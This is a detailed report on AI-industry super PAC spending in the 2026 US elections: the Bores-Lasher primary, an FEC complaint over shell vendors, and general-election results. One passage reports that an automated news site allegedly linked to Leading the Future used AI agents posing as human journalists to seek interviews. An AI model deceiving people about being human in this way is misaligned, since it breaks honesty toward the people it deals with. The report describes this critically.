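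Bores received a great deal of national attention for an assemblyman. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, joked that he had sometimes wondered whether Bores was working with the people attacking him.

But Bores found it harder to present himself as an underdog once outside groups began spending to support him. Public First, the rival network, had not yet decided whom to support in February, according to Wright, but by mid-June its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent more than $6 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back and pledged about $3.5 million. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Two smaller groups also supported Bores: DREAM NYC, whose only disclosed donor was an Anthropic employee, and Guardrails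 Alliance, which had money from teachers' and professors' unions. These groups' ads presented him as standing up to Big Tech while right-wing billionaires tried to buy the seat.

The network then accused Bores of having been bought by an AI company. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress, as Leading the Future had predicted. Several of Bores's opponents made the same charge in debates. Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

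Bores replied that the fight was between two ideologies and that teachers, technology workers and progressive activists were on his side. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday that it was "two philosophical movements fighting it out". He said the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave its $20 million.

Both sides were partly right. Bores wrote his AI bill before Public First existed, and unions with no stake in Anthropic supported him. But AI companies' investors and employees supplied much of the money behind him, and as of February only 12% of the contributions to his campaign came from the district. Vlasto's complaint about dark money also applied to his own network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

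### Adding up the money

Published totals for the race run from $21.3 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they cover different groups of spenders.

In the narrowest count, Sledge found from FEC records that the two AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, close to the roughly $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. After the November election, Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, put Public First's spending at about $15 million and Think Big's at more than $8.1 million. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives a similar total for the two networks. The widely quoted $27 million, from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026),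 includes spending by other groups that favor AI safety.

| Total | Whose spending it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Think Big and Public First | Sledge |
| More than $23 million | Think Big and Public First | KERA News |
| $27 million | Think Big ($8 million) and all pro-safety AI groups ($19 million) | Rogelberg |
| More than $29 million | All AI and technology groups | KERA News |
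| More than $40 million | All outside groups | Sataua |

The first two rows differ by about $2 million, and the difference is on Public First's side. Sledge counts only spending for or against Bores, so he would have left out any advertising about the other candidates. Late or corrected filings could also explain it.

Larsen's super PAC spent $3.3 million, which accounts for most of the difference between $23 million and $27 million. Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, which must have gone to a super PAC because the sum is so large. That and the $29 million from AI and technology groups add up to $39 million. Other outside groups would account for the rest.

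By any of these counts, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him, and by Rogelberg's figures, more than twice as much. Bores said in his concession statement that the industry's donors had spent "over $10 million" against him. They had pledged that amount, but the filings show they spent about $8.2 million.

Public First also devoted a larger share of its spending to the race. By Sledge's figures, more than half of what it spent on the year's primaries went to the Bores race, compared with about 30% for Leading the Future. Think Big alone spent about $76 for each vote cast in the primary, ten times what American Mission had spent per vote in Laurie Buckhout's primary. All the outside groups together spent about $370 per vote.

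### The result

Lasher won by 4,303 votes.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

In his victory speech, Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he said. He also promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores. A week earlier, Carson had said "We win either way" and called Lasher "very good on AI issues too."

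Public First had spent at least $13 million on a race it could not lose. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First did so because it wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought both networks were largely sending signals to other politicians, with Leading the Future threatening those who regulate AI without the industry's input and Public First promising to support them.

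### Did the attacks make Bores a contender?

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safeguards, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated" him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Journalists mostly agreed. KERA News reported that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile, and *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw and said that his popularity had "surged" after the super PAC targeted him.

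The polls support only part of this account.

| Date | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | Not given separately |
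| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |

Bores started low, but he was still polling at 9% in early February, more than two months after the network had named him as its target and after two rounds of attack advertising. If the attacks created a backlash, it took a while to affect voters. The timing is uncertain, because a Public Policy Polling survey in late February already had him at 20%. Most of these polling firms work for Democratic campaigns or groups, which may publish only the polls that suit them.

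Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for Calvin's argument. GQR found that Bores gained 15 points between late winter and mid-May, while Lasher gained 12 without any AI super PAC attacking him. Few voters knew either assemblyman in February, and both gained as the primary approached, while Schlossberg, who was already famous, lost support. Bores would probably have gained some support even if no AI super PAC had attacked him. His national publicity may have helped him become the main alternative to Lasher, but it can't explain the whole increase.

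The money spent on his behalf came too late to have caused that rise. He was level with Lasher by mid-May, and by early June the groups supporting him had spent only about $6.5 million. Rogelberg put their final total at $19 million, so they spent roughly two-thirds of it in the last two and a half weeks. The day before the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* still put the two networks' combined spending at just over $15 million, though some of the later increase may reflect filings that had not yet been counted.

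### Did the attacks beat him?

Leading the Future could argue that its advertising worked, since Bores lost a close race. He would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about one in twenty, had chosen him instead. Attack advertising worth $8.2 million could have changed that many votes.

However, Lasher's lead over Bores barely changed while most of the money was spent. Leaving out undecided voters, Emerson's May poll had Lasher ahead by about three points, 32% to 29%, and he won by four. The poll's margin of error was 4.8 points, so it could easily have missed a real shift, and the two networks' advertising may have canceled out. But there is no sign that Bores's support collapsed late in the race.

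Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and from Nadler, the retiring congressman, as well as $10 million from Bloomberg, which was more than Think Big spent against Bores. He won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, but he also did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores lived and which he represented in the Assembly. Bores did best in neighborhoods with younger voters, such as Kips Bay. Older voters watch more television, so the ICE advertisements could explain this pattern, but Bloomberg's money could explain it equally well. Older voters may also have cared more about Nadler's endorsement.

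According to Rogelberg, Lasher had been expected to win anyway. Other observers thought the race was close, and on the day of the vote Gizmodo (2026) reported that Lasher and Bores were level in the latest polls. Leading the Future claimed no credit. Asked about the defeat, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as an admission that the network had not been responsible. The network may also have had little reason to celebrate, because Lasher supported the RAISE Act too.

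### Was anyone frightened?

Bores's defeat, like those of Fairshake's targets, could frighten other politicians even if the advertising did not cause it. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed database, told KERA News before the result that whichever side won would use its victories as "a threat towards other candidates".

The best evidence that the threat had some effect came from Bores, who wrote that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI. He was campaigning at the time and had good reason to make the industry look powerful. If his claim is true, the leaders may have been responding as much to how much money the network had as to its attacks on him.

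The politicians whose behavior is on record mostly did the opposite. On June 4, when Think Big's advertising was near its peak, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that Bores had co-sponsored. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his state Senate election after openly criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Within a week, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, published an AI plan that Janssen (2026), in *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*, considered stricter than Senator Bernie Sanders's. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by September, possible Democratic presidential candidates were competing to respond to public anxiety about AI. Bores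 told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that even the questions about AI policy were still "up for grabs".

These examples can't show how many legislators quietly decided to leave AI alone, since a politician who drops a bill out of fear rarely announces it. But if the warning had worked well, fewer people should have been willing to challenge the industry in public after June than before, and there seem to have been more. Sledge argues that the race also made the industry itself more cautious in the general election.

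It is less clear that the fight made voters care about AI. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) treated the race as a measure of how much the issue mattered, but it was a poor measure because Bores and Lasher largely agreed. Almost three-quarters of the votes went to supporters of the RAISE Act, but the result cannot show how many voters had AI in mind. In a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. AI was also in the news for many other reasons, including job losses and the spread of data centers. The campaign against Bores made him well known among politicians and journalists who follow AI, but it probably had much less effect on what most voters thought about AI.

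## May to October 2026: the complaint over who was paid

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing American Mission and Think Big of hiding whom they paid. American Mission had sent nearly all its money to a new company, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had sent nearly all of its to another, Lantern Production Consultants. If other firms made the ads, ran the polls and sent the text messages, the two super PACs' reports do not name them.

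### What a committee must report about its payments

Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, and to give their address and the date, amount and purpose of each payment. This leaves open whether the committee must also disclose payments made by the companies it hires, such as those a super PAC's advertising agency makes to television stations, camera crews and printers.

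In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that the campaign did not have to list the companies its media firm paid. According to the Campaign Legal Center, that answer depended on the firm being separate from the campaign and sharing no staff with it, having negotiated its contract with the campaign at arm's length, and expecting to have other clients.

In later cases the FEC limited this exception. Steve Stockman, a Texas Republican, ran much of his campaign spending through a company that one of his campaign officials had started. The company worked out of the campaign's headquarters and did little for anyone else, so the FEC decided that it was not separate enough from the campaign.

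Other campaigns used a real vendor to pass money to someone the vendor had not hired. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for phone calls through his media firm and later admitted he had wanted to hide his dealings with a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. Both campaigns settled with the FEC.

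### The case against Summit Ridge and Lantern

By late April 2026, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $4,152,882, about 95% of its total spending, and Think Big had paid Lantern $6,499,447, about 97% of its total. The Campaign Legal Center gives American Mission's share as 94.4%, but that figure leaves out $29,879 in smaller payments.

The complaint's argument follows the Mondale opinion. Lantern's only known customer was Think Big, and Summit Ridge's only known customers were American Mission and American Mission Florida, the network's committee for state races. Neither company seemed to be looking for other clients, since they had no websites and did not advertise.

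The new companies also charged for more kinds of work than they could easily have done themselves. Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, direct mail, text messages, print and cable advertising, and several types of consulting. A few entries look more like the costs of running a payment account. American Mission paid Summit Ridge a $2,500 "bank fee", and Think Big paid Lantern $25 for "payment processing". Think Big gave no purpose for one $13,500 payment.

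Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, about six weeks before the network's first candidate advertisements. Each gave the address of a mailbox service in Nevada, one in Reno and the other in Sparks. The Campaign Legal Center infers that people connected with the network set them up, but acknowledges that the public record does not show who their officers or employees are.

The complaint concluded from this that the companies were extensions of the super PACs, and that the super PACs therefore had to name the firms that did the work. It asked the FEC to investigate, impose civil penalties and order the committees to stop.

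Any explanation of why a super PAC would hide its vendors is a guess. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests the vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. Political consultants usually serve only one party, and some may not have wanted to be seen working for a network that supports both.

The reports also don't show whether any of the money went to Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt's consulting firm. There is no evidence that it did, but the question is fair. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Targeted Victory created an earlier nonprofit, American Resolve, which then sent most of its money to the firm.

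### The defense

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The best legal argument in their favor is in a footnote to the complaint.

In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC. In their view, a committee has to report subcontractors only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for the intended recipient. On this reading, Summit Ridge could work only for American Mission and still be a lawful general contractor, as long as it chose and supervised the firms that made the advertisements. The commissioners also took the Campaign Legal Center's 2021 request to the FEC for a broader rule on subcontractors as a sign that the existing law was uncertain. The Campaign Legal Center calls their reading "legally flawed" and says it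 wanted the new rule for situations that the existing one does not cover. Its lawsuit over the dismissal was still before a federal appeals court when it filed the complaint about the AI super PACs.

The evidence is also weaker than in the older cases. Jenkins admitted what he had done, and the FEC knew that a Stockman campaign official ran the company in question. Nobody outside the network has shown who runs Summit Ridge or Lantern, and many legitimate companies register in Delaware and rent a mailbox.

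However, the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open an investigation, which is how it would find out who runs the companies. The evidence seems to meet that standard, because the two companies were formed on the same day, have no other clients and received nearly all the money. Proving a violation would take much more evidence, including records of what the companies did with the money.

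The Campaign Legal Center also made similar complaints outside the AI industry. One was about Lead Left PAC, which advertised in Democratic primaries. Another was about Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas whose campaign reported that over 99% of its 2026 spending went to one obscure entity.

### One filing, from the Oklahoma Senate primary

American Mission kept using Summit Ridge after the complaint. American Mission's June 10, 2026 report covers its first advertising for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma.

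| Date of payment | Amount | Payee | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | $101,980.44 | Summit Ridge Media Group | Media placement, text messages |
| June 8 | $118,636.11 | Summit Ridge Media Group | Media placement, media production |
| Total | $220,616.55 | | |

The advertising went out on June 9, so the committee met the 24-hour deadline. Its treasurer, Britney Gonzalez, certified under penalty of perjury that the committee had not coordinated the spending with any candidate. The same filing lists $330,084.69 for Barry Moore's runoff in Alabama, also paid entirely to Summit Ridge.

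An Oklahoma voter who found this report six days before the primary could learn which super PAC was advertising about Hern, how much it had spent and roughly on what. The voter would have learned from American Mission's regular reports that its money came mainly from Leading the Future.

But the voter could not learn how much of the $101,980.44 paid for text messages, how many people received them, or whose phone list the sender used. "Media placement" could mean television, radio or the internet. The report doesn't show who made the advertisements or whether Summit Ridge kept a fee. Nor does it show whether a firm that worked on them had recently worked for Hern's campaign, which can matter under the coordination rules. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an outsider checking for it would normally start by comparing the two lists of vendors.

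Naming the real vendors would fill only some of these gaps. If American Mission had hired an established agency directly, its report would list that agency instead of Summit Ridge and could otherwise be identical. Under the Mondale opinion, the agency's payments to television stations could stay private.

The same is true of the $4.12 million American Mission spent on advertising up to late April. All of it can be matched to seven Republican candidates, from Chris Gober in December to Jim Kingston in April, but none of it can be matched to any company other than Summit Ridge.

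The advertisements themselves are easier to find when they run online. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), the investigative group Bellingcat analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns about candidates. It took examples from both AI networks from Google's public archive of political advertising, where anyone can watch the videos and see which super PAC paid for them.

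### $38.7 million and no decision

By late October, The Intercept estimated that Leading the Future had paid more than $30 million through the new Delaware companies. Its separate figures add up to $38.7 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's findings, says American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million since December 2025 and Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million. The super PACs paid about $28 million of that total after the period the complaint covers, so the complaint did not lead them to change how they paid.

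Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept it was "possible" that the vendors did not want to appear in FEC reports.

The Tech Oversight Project similarly accuses the network's main committee, Leading the Future, of hiding its communications and strategy consultants by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint doesn't cover those payments.

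The FEC did not rule on the complaint, because it still had no quorum. Its staff could process new complaints and responses, but only the commissioners can open an investigation. Federal law allows a complainant to sue the FEC if it takes no action within 120 days, a period that ended on September 2 for this complaint. In another case in April, the FEC told a court that it could not authorize its own defense without a quorum, which would also have been an obstacle in such a suit.

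The FEC may soon be able to decide the complaint. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that on December 7 the Senate was about to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would restore the quorum. The two remaining commissioners are Democrats, and enforcement takes four votes, so all four members would have to agree. The three commissioners who dismissed the MAGA PAC complaint have left, so much would depend on whether Stow and Woodson share their Republican predecessors' view of subcontractors. Under the five-year limit, the FEC could still act on the earliest payments until December 2030.

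Public First's critics complain about its donors more than its vendors. According to Koltai, Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. If the nonprofit kept Anthropic's donations out of elections, as Anthropic required, this $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. A voter who wants to know whose interests an advertisement serves would learn more from these donors' names than from the name of an undisclosed vendor.

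Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes this criticism of Public First's side but also faults Leading the Future's donor disclosure. As a government contractor, Perplexity could not legally give to a super PAC, and its $100,000 came through Perplex AI, a technically separate company.

### Influencers, fake critics and an automated news site

What the public knows about the less visible work of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, comes from journalists and watchdog groups.

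On May 1, Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers, at first mainly lifestyle influencers, to promote the US AI industry. The campaign encouraged them to discuss how Chinese progress in AI could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, had told Politico in January that he expected the most effective messages to be about reviving American manufacturing and helping consumers. The objection to this common form of advertising is that followers may take a paid political message for a personal opinion.

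In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to several social media accounts run under false identities. The best known, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted praise for China, attacks on innovation and memes that promoted violence to stop AI. Build American AI replied, without denying involvement, that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. The purpose of @JonathanDoomer is disputed. Bleeding the Future, a campaign that asks politicians to refuse the network's money, alleges that the account was meant to "frame activists", while Politico described it as a caricature of what the network thought its opponents believed. Either way, readers could have mistaken the posts for the views of real AI safety advocates.

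The evidence is weakest for the network's alleged link to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site. In April the publication Model Republic reported that the site used AI agents posing as human journalists to ask people for interviews. The site published nearly 100 articles, which included real quotations gathered this way. Model Republic also found that the coverage closely matched Leading the Future's policy goals and targeted researchers and advocates who were wary of rapid AI development. It concluded that the super PAC "appears to be using" the site. Bleeding the Future alleges that the network also funds the site. Similar opinions cannot establish funding, since many people outside the network also oppose AI regulation. Payments from Build American AI to a publisher would not appear in any FEC report.

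## July to December 2026: the general election and its aftermath

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November 3 general election, just over a third of what it spent on the primaries. Most of the money went to safe seats. Its candidates did badly in the closest races. In North Carolina, for example, Laurie Buckhout lost to Don Davis. The most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator whose opponent had made data centers an issue.

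### Plenty of money, little spending

The network could have spent much more, as its main committee had $31.5 million at the end of June. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios the money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and Axios said the biggest spending might still be to come.

By October 26, the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million across its committees, according to figures from The Intercept cited by Sataua. The final total was about $10 million, according to WIRED, as reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

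Sledge calculated that general election races that either party could win had received only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending. The two networks had spent at least $58 million by then, so 5% would be about $3 million.

The later money also seems to have favored Republicans. Leading the Future had divided its support almost evenly between the parties in the primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups as a whole had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by the end of October. That count is probably incomplete, because it lists Ritchie Torres as the only Democrat who received more than $1 million, but Think Big had spent more than that on three others.

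### Why the network held back

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks corporate political spending, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, can strain local electricity and water supplies.

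The polls that Rouhandeh cites support Claypool. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their own communities. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *Voters are fed up with data centers*, that both parties had by then spent millions of dollars on advertisements attacking data centers. The networks had mostly been able to keep AI out of their advertising in the primaries, but in the fall a candidate who accepted the industry's help risked giving the opponent a popular line of attack.

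Unpopularity is probably only part of the explanation. The contested races would decide which party controlled Congress, and a network that wants allies in both parties angers one of them whenever it backs a candidate in such a race. Leading the Future had already annoyed the White House by planning to support Democrats. Advertising also tends to affect general elections less than primaries.

The industry kept advertising, but some of the money moved from candidates to data centers. At the end of August, an AI advocacy group started a campaign for data centers in battleground states (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). The group, apparently Build American AI, said it had $50 million for such campaigns and would begin in three states (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). That would be five times what Leading the Future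 spent on the general election. As with the network's earlier announcements, no FEC filing exists to check the $50 million against.

### Brockman and Altman

Leading the Future also had less reason to expect new money. Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million in 2025, told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called it "so much of a distraction". If he was backing out, he must have promised the second gift earlier, so it may have been one of the pledges in the network's announced totals.

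Days later, Politico published an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as an admission of failure, but Altman was talking about the whole industry and was not one of the network's known donors. He also said in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

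Altman spoke a month before the election, when Leading the Future had an almost perfect record in the primaries since March. He probably meant that the money was not making AI more popular or winning the industry the policies it wanted, rather than that the group's candidates were losing. Later that month, Landymore (2026) argued in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that AI donors were not getting the political capital they had hoped for.

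### Darline Graham in South Carolina

American Mission joined a contested Senate race in South Carolina. Darline Graham, who had succeeded her brother, Lindsey Graham, was defending the seat against Annie Andrews, a Democrat and pediatrician.

American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, together spent $4,801,981 supporting Graham, according to Sataua. Rouhandeh put the total from pro-AI groups at $4.5 million, more than three times what any other candidate received from them. Molly White of the Citation Needed database gave a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). This is odd because Sataua's figure comes from White's own database. Leaving out the primaries cannot explain the difference, since White's figure includes Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election.

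Stan describes the two super PACs as linked to Leading the Future, and Hunt appears to speak for both. It is less clear how the money was divided between them. Super PACs may coordinate with each other, but a shared spokesman does not show that the same people funded both.

American Mission probably spent at least $1.1 million of the $4.8 million total. By late September, *Data Center Darline* (2026), a website promoting Andrews, was attacking Graham over "a pro-AI super PAC" that had spent more than $1.1 million on the race. The website named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors to the super PAC, which fits American Mission. If so, Building the Future spent at most $3.7 million, and less if American Mission kept advertising in October. WIRED's $10 million figure probably excludes Building the Future's spending. If it included the whole $4.8 million, Leading the Future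 could hardly have spent most of its money in safe seats.

Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The website quotes Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and connects her position to the industry's money. It also accuses her of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers as one of her first acts in the Senate. One of the articles it links to as evidence is about the 2025 budget law, which passed before she became a senator.

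*AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026) reported that 13 of South Carolina's 46 counties had adopted moratoriums on data centers since January, six of them in September. Residents in Spartanburg had gone to court over a project worth nearly $3 billion.

Like the AI groups, a Republican super PAC spent heavily to support Graham, putting $5 million into the race in the fall as President Trump stepped up his attacks on Andrews, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026). Graham still lost, 46.7% to 51.1%, in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points two years earlier.

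Republicans did badly across the country, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers had helped the Democrats. White's list of results shows that Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Ohio, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas, and it records no Leading the Future money in those races. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day, according to Stan. Graham might well have lost without the AI industry's help, but that help had given Andrews something to campaign against.

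### Buckhout loses to Davis again

Buckhout conceded to Davis, who led by about 50.1% to 46.8% in the count published the day after the election. His 3.3-point lead was larger than the 1.7-point margin by which he beat her in 2024, despite the new district lines.

American Mission does not seem to have helped Buckhout again after the March primary, since White lists its $509,000 only as primary spending. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI regulation and had supported Alex Bores in New York, spent $612,000 opposing her. It had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, so it must have raised more for the fall campaign.

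The network had the money to answer Guardrails Alliance several times over. Its absence was consistent with its general avoidance of contested seats.

### The other candidates

Flint's defeat in Montana was more surprising. When American Mission announced its support for him in April, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. He conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, who led by almost six points. American Mission's total spending on Flint, $590,428, matches what it spent in the primary, so it seems to have spent nothing on him in the fall either.

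The table covers the competitive November races in which Sataua or White reported a result for a candidate whom either network supported or opposed. The percentages are from the November 4 count.

| Candidate | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million in support from American Mission and Building the Future | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
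| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana, 1st district | $590,428 in support from American Mission | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina, 1st | $509,067 in support from American Mission | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida, 25th | $259,574 in support from Think Big | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer, Republican | Florida, 25th | $857,426 in support from Public First | Lost to Moskowitz |
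| Pete Ricketts, Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 in support from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Rhett Marques, Republican | Alabama, 2nd | $960,000 in support from Public First | Lost |
| Gabe Evans, Republican | Colorado, 8th | $600,000 in opposition from Public First | Lost |

Leading the Future lost three of these races and won one. Jay Feely's race in Arizona, where American Mission had spent $616,000 in the primary, was still too close to call on November 4.

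The win came in Florida, where the two networks supported opposing candidates. Public First spent more than three times as much on Singer as Think Big spent on Moskowitz, a sitting congressman. CNBC reported a slightly higher figure for Think Big, $310,000, which changes the ratio little.

The network's candidates in safe seats did better, as expected. Torres won easily in New York, and so did Josh Gottheimer in New Jersey. Citation Needed listed both seats as solidly Democratic.

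Public First succeeded in two of its four races in the table, but it spent about twice as much on the two candidates who lost. Its clearest success was against Evans, a sitting congressman who lost to Manny Rutinel. Rutinel had also received $977,000 in primary support from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back. White warns against counting Rutinel's victory as a win for the AI industry as a whole, since the companies disagree about how Congress should regulate them.

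### How the tallies differ

Sataua's total of $79 million for AI super PACs covers 68 House and Senate seats and includes the primaries and groups outside the two networks. She found that most of the money arrived early in the year. Stan concludes more broadly from her tally of the closest races that most of the Republicans either side supported lost.

White's tally, which looks much worse for the industry, combines AI money with cryptocurrency money. The two industries spent $250 million together, of which $170 million came from crypto, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is close to Sataua's total, as expected, since both figures come from White's database.

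The morning after the election, White counted 12 competitive races with a result. The side that crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of them. Across the 12 races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

Most of the losing total came from one race in Ohio, where Fairshake and other crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. The AI money that White lists in the nine losses adds up to only about $7 million, including about $1 million from Public First. Leading the Future spent money in only one of the nine, the Graham race. White put Buckhout's race in a separate "mixed" category because AI groups had spent money on both sides.

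The conservative Alliance for a Better Future, another group focused on AI, accounts for about $2 million of the $7 million. It supported Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all of them lost. Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted strict AI regulation, won in Michigan. In Kansas, the group bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it.

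Brown's victory still mattered to Leading the Future, which had copied Fairshake's method. Fairshake had claimed credit for Brown's defeat in 2024. White wrote that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress depended on fear, and that legislators now had "a lot less reason" to be afraid.

### Two accounts of the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results partly support this, because Leading the Future lost its most expensive race and El-Sayed won. But Republicans lost many races in which neither network was involved, and two of Public First's candidates also lost. Public First has large donors in the AI industry, so "the AI industry" here can only mean the part of the industry that opposes it.

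White wrote that the crypto and AI industries denied having lost. Her clearest example was the crypto group Fairshake, whose spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could produce a similarly impressive figure, because it too had put most of its general election money into safe seats.

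In 2026, some candidates lost races for seats considered safe. White's breakdown of crypto spending includes four races in which the industry helped a favorite win the primary, but the candidate lost in November.

Brockman gave The Wall Street Journal an interview after the election. *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brockman invoked the sugar beet factories of the past, while Dina Powell McCormick of Meta called data center workers heroes. Shultz thought both were condescending to voters.

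### The money left over

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, according to WIRED, as cited by Stan. Its last filing before the election showed $34 million across its committees, so its balance fell by nearly $14 million. Even if it spent the whole $10 million for general election advertising after that filing, almost $4 million would have gone elsewhere. That money may have gone to state races, staff, consultants or other groups, or the two balances may cover different sets of accounts.

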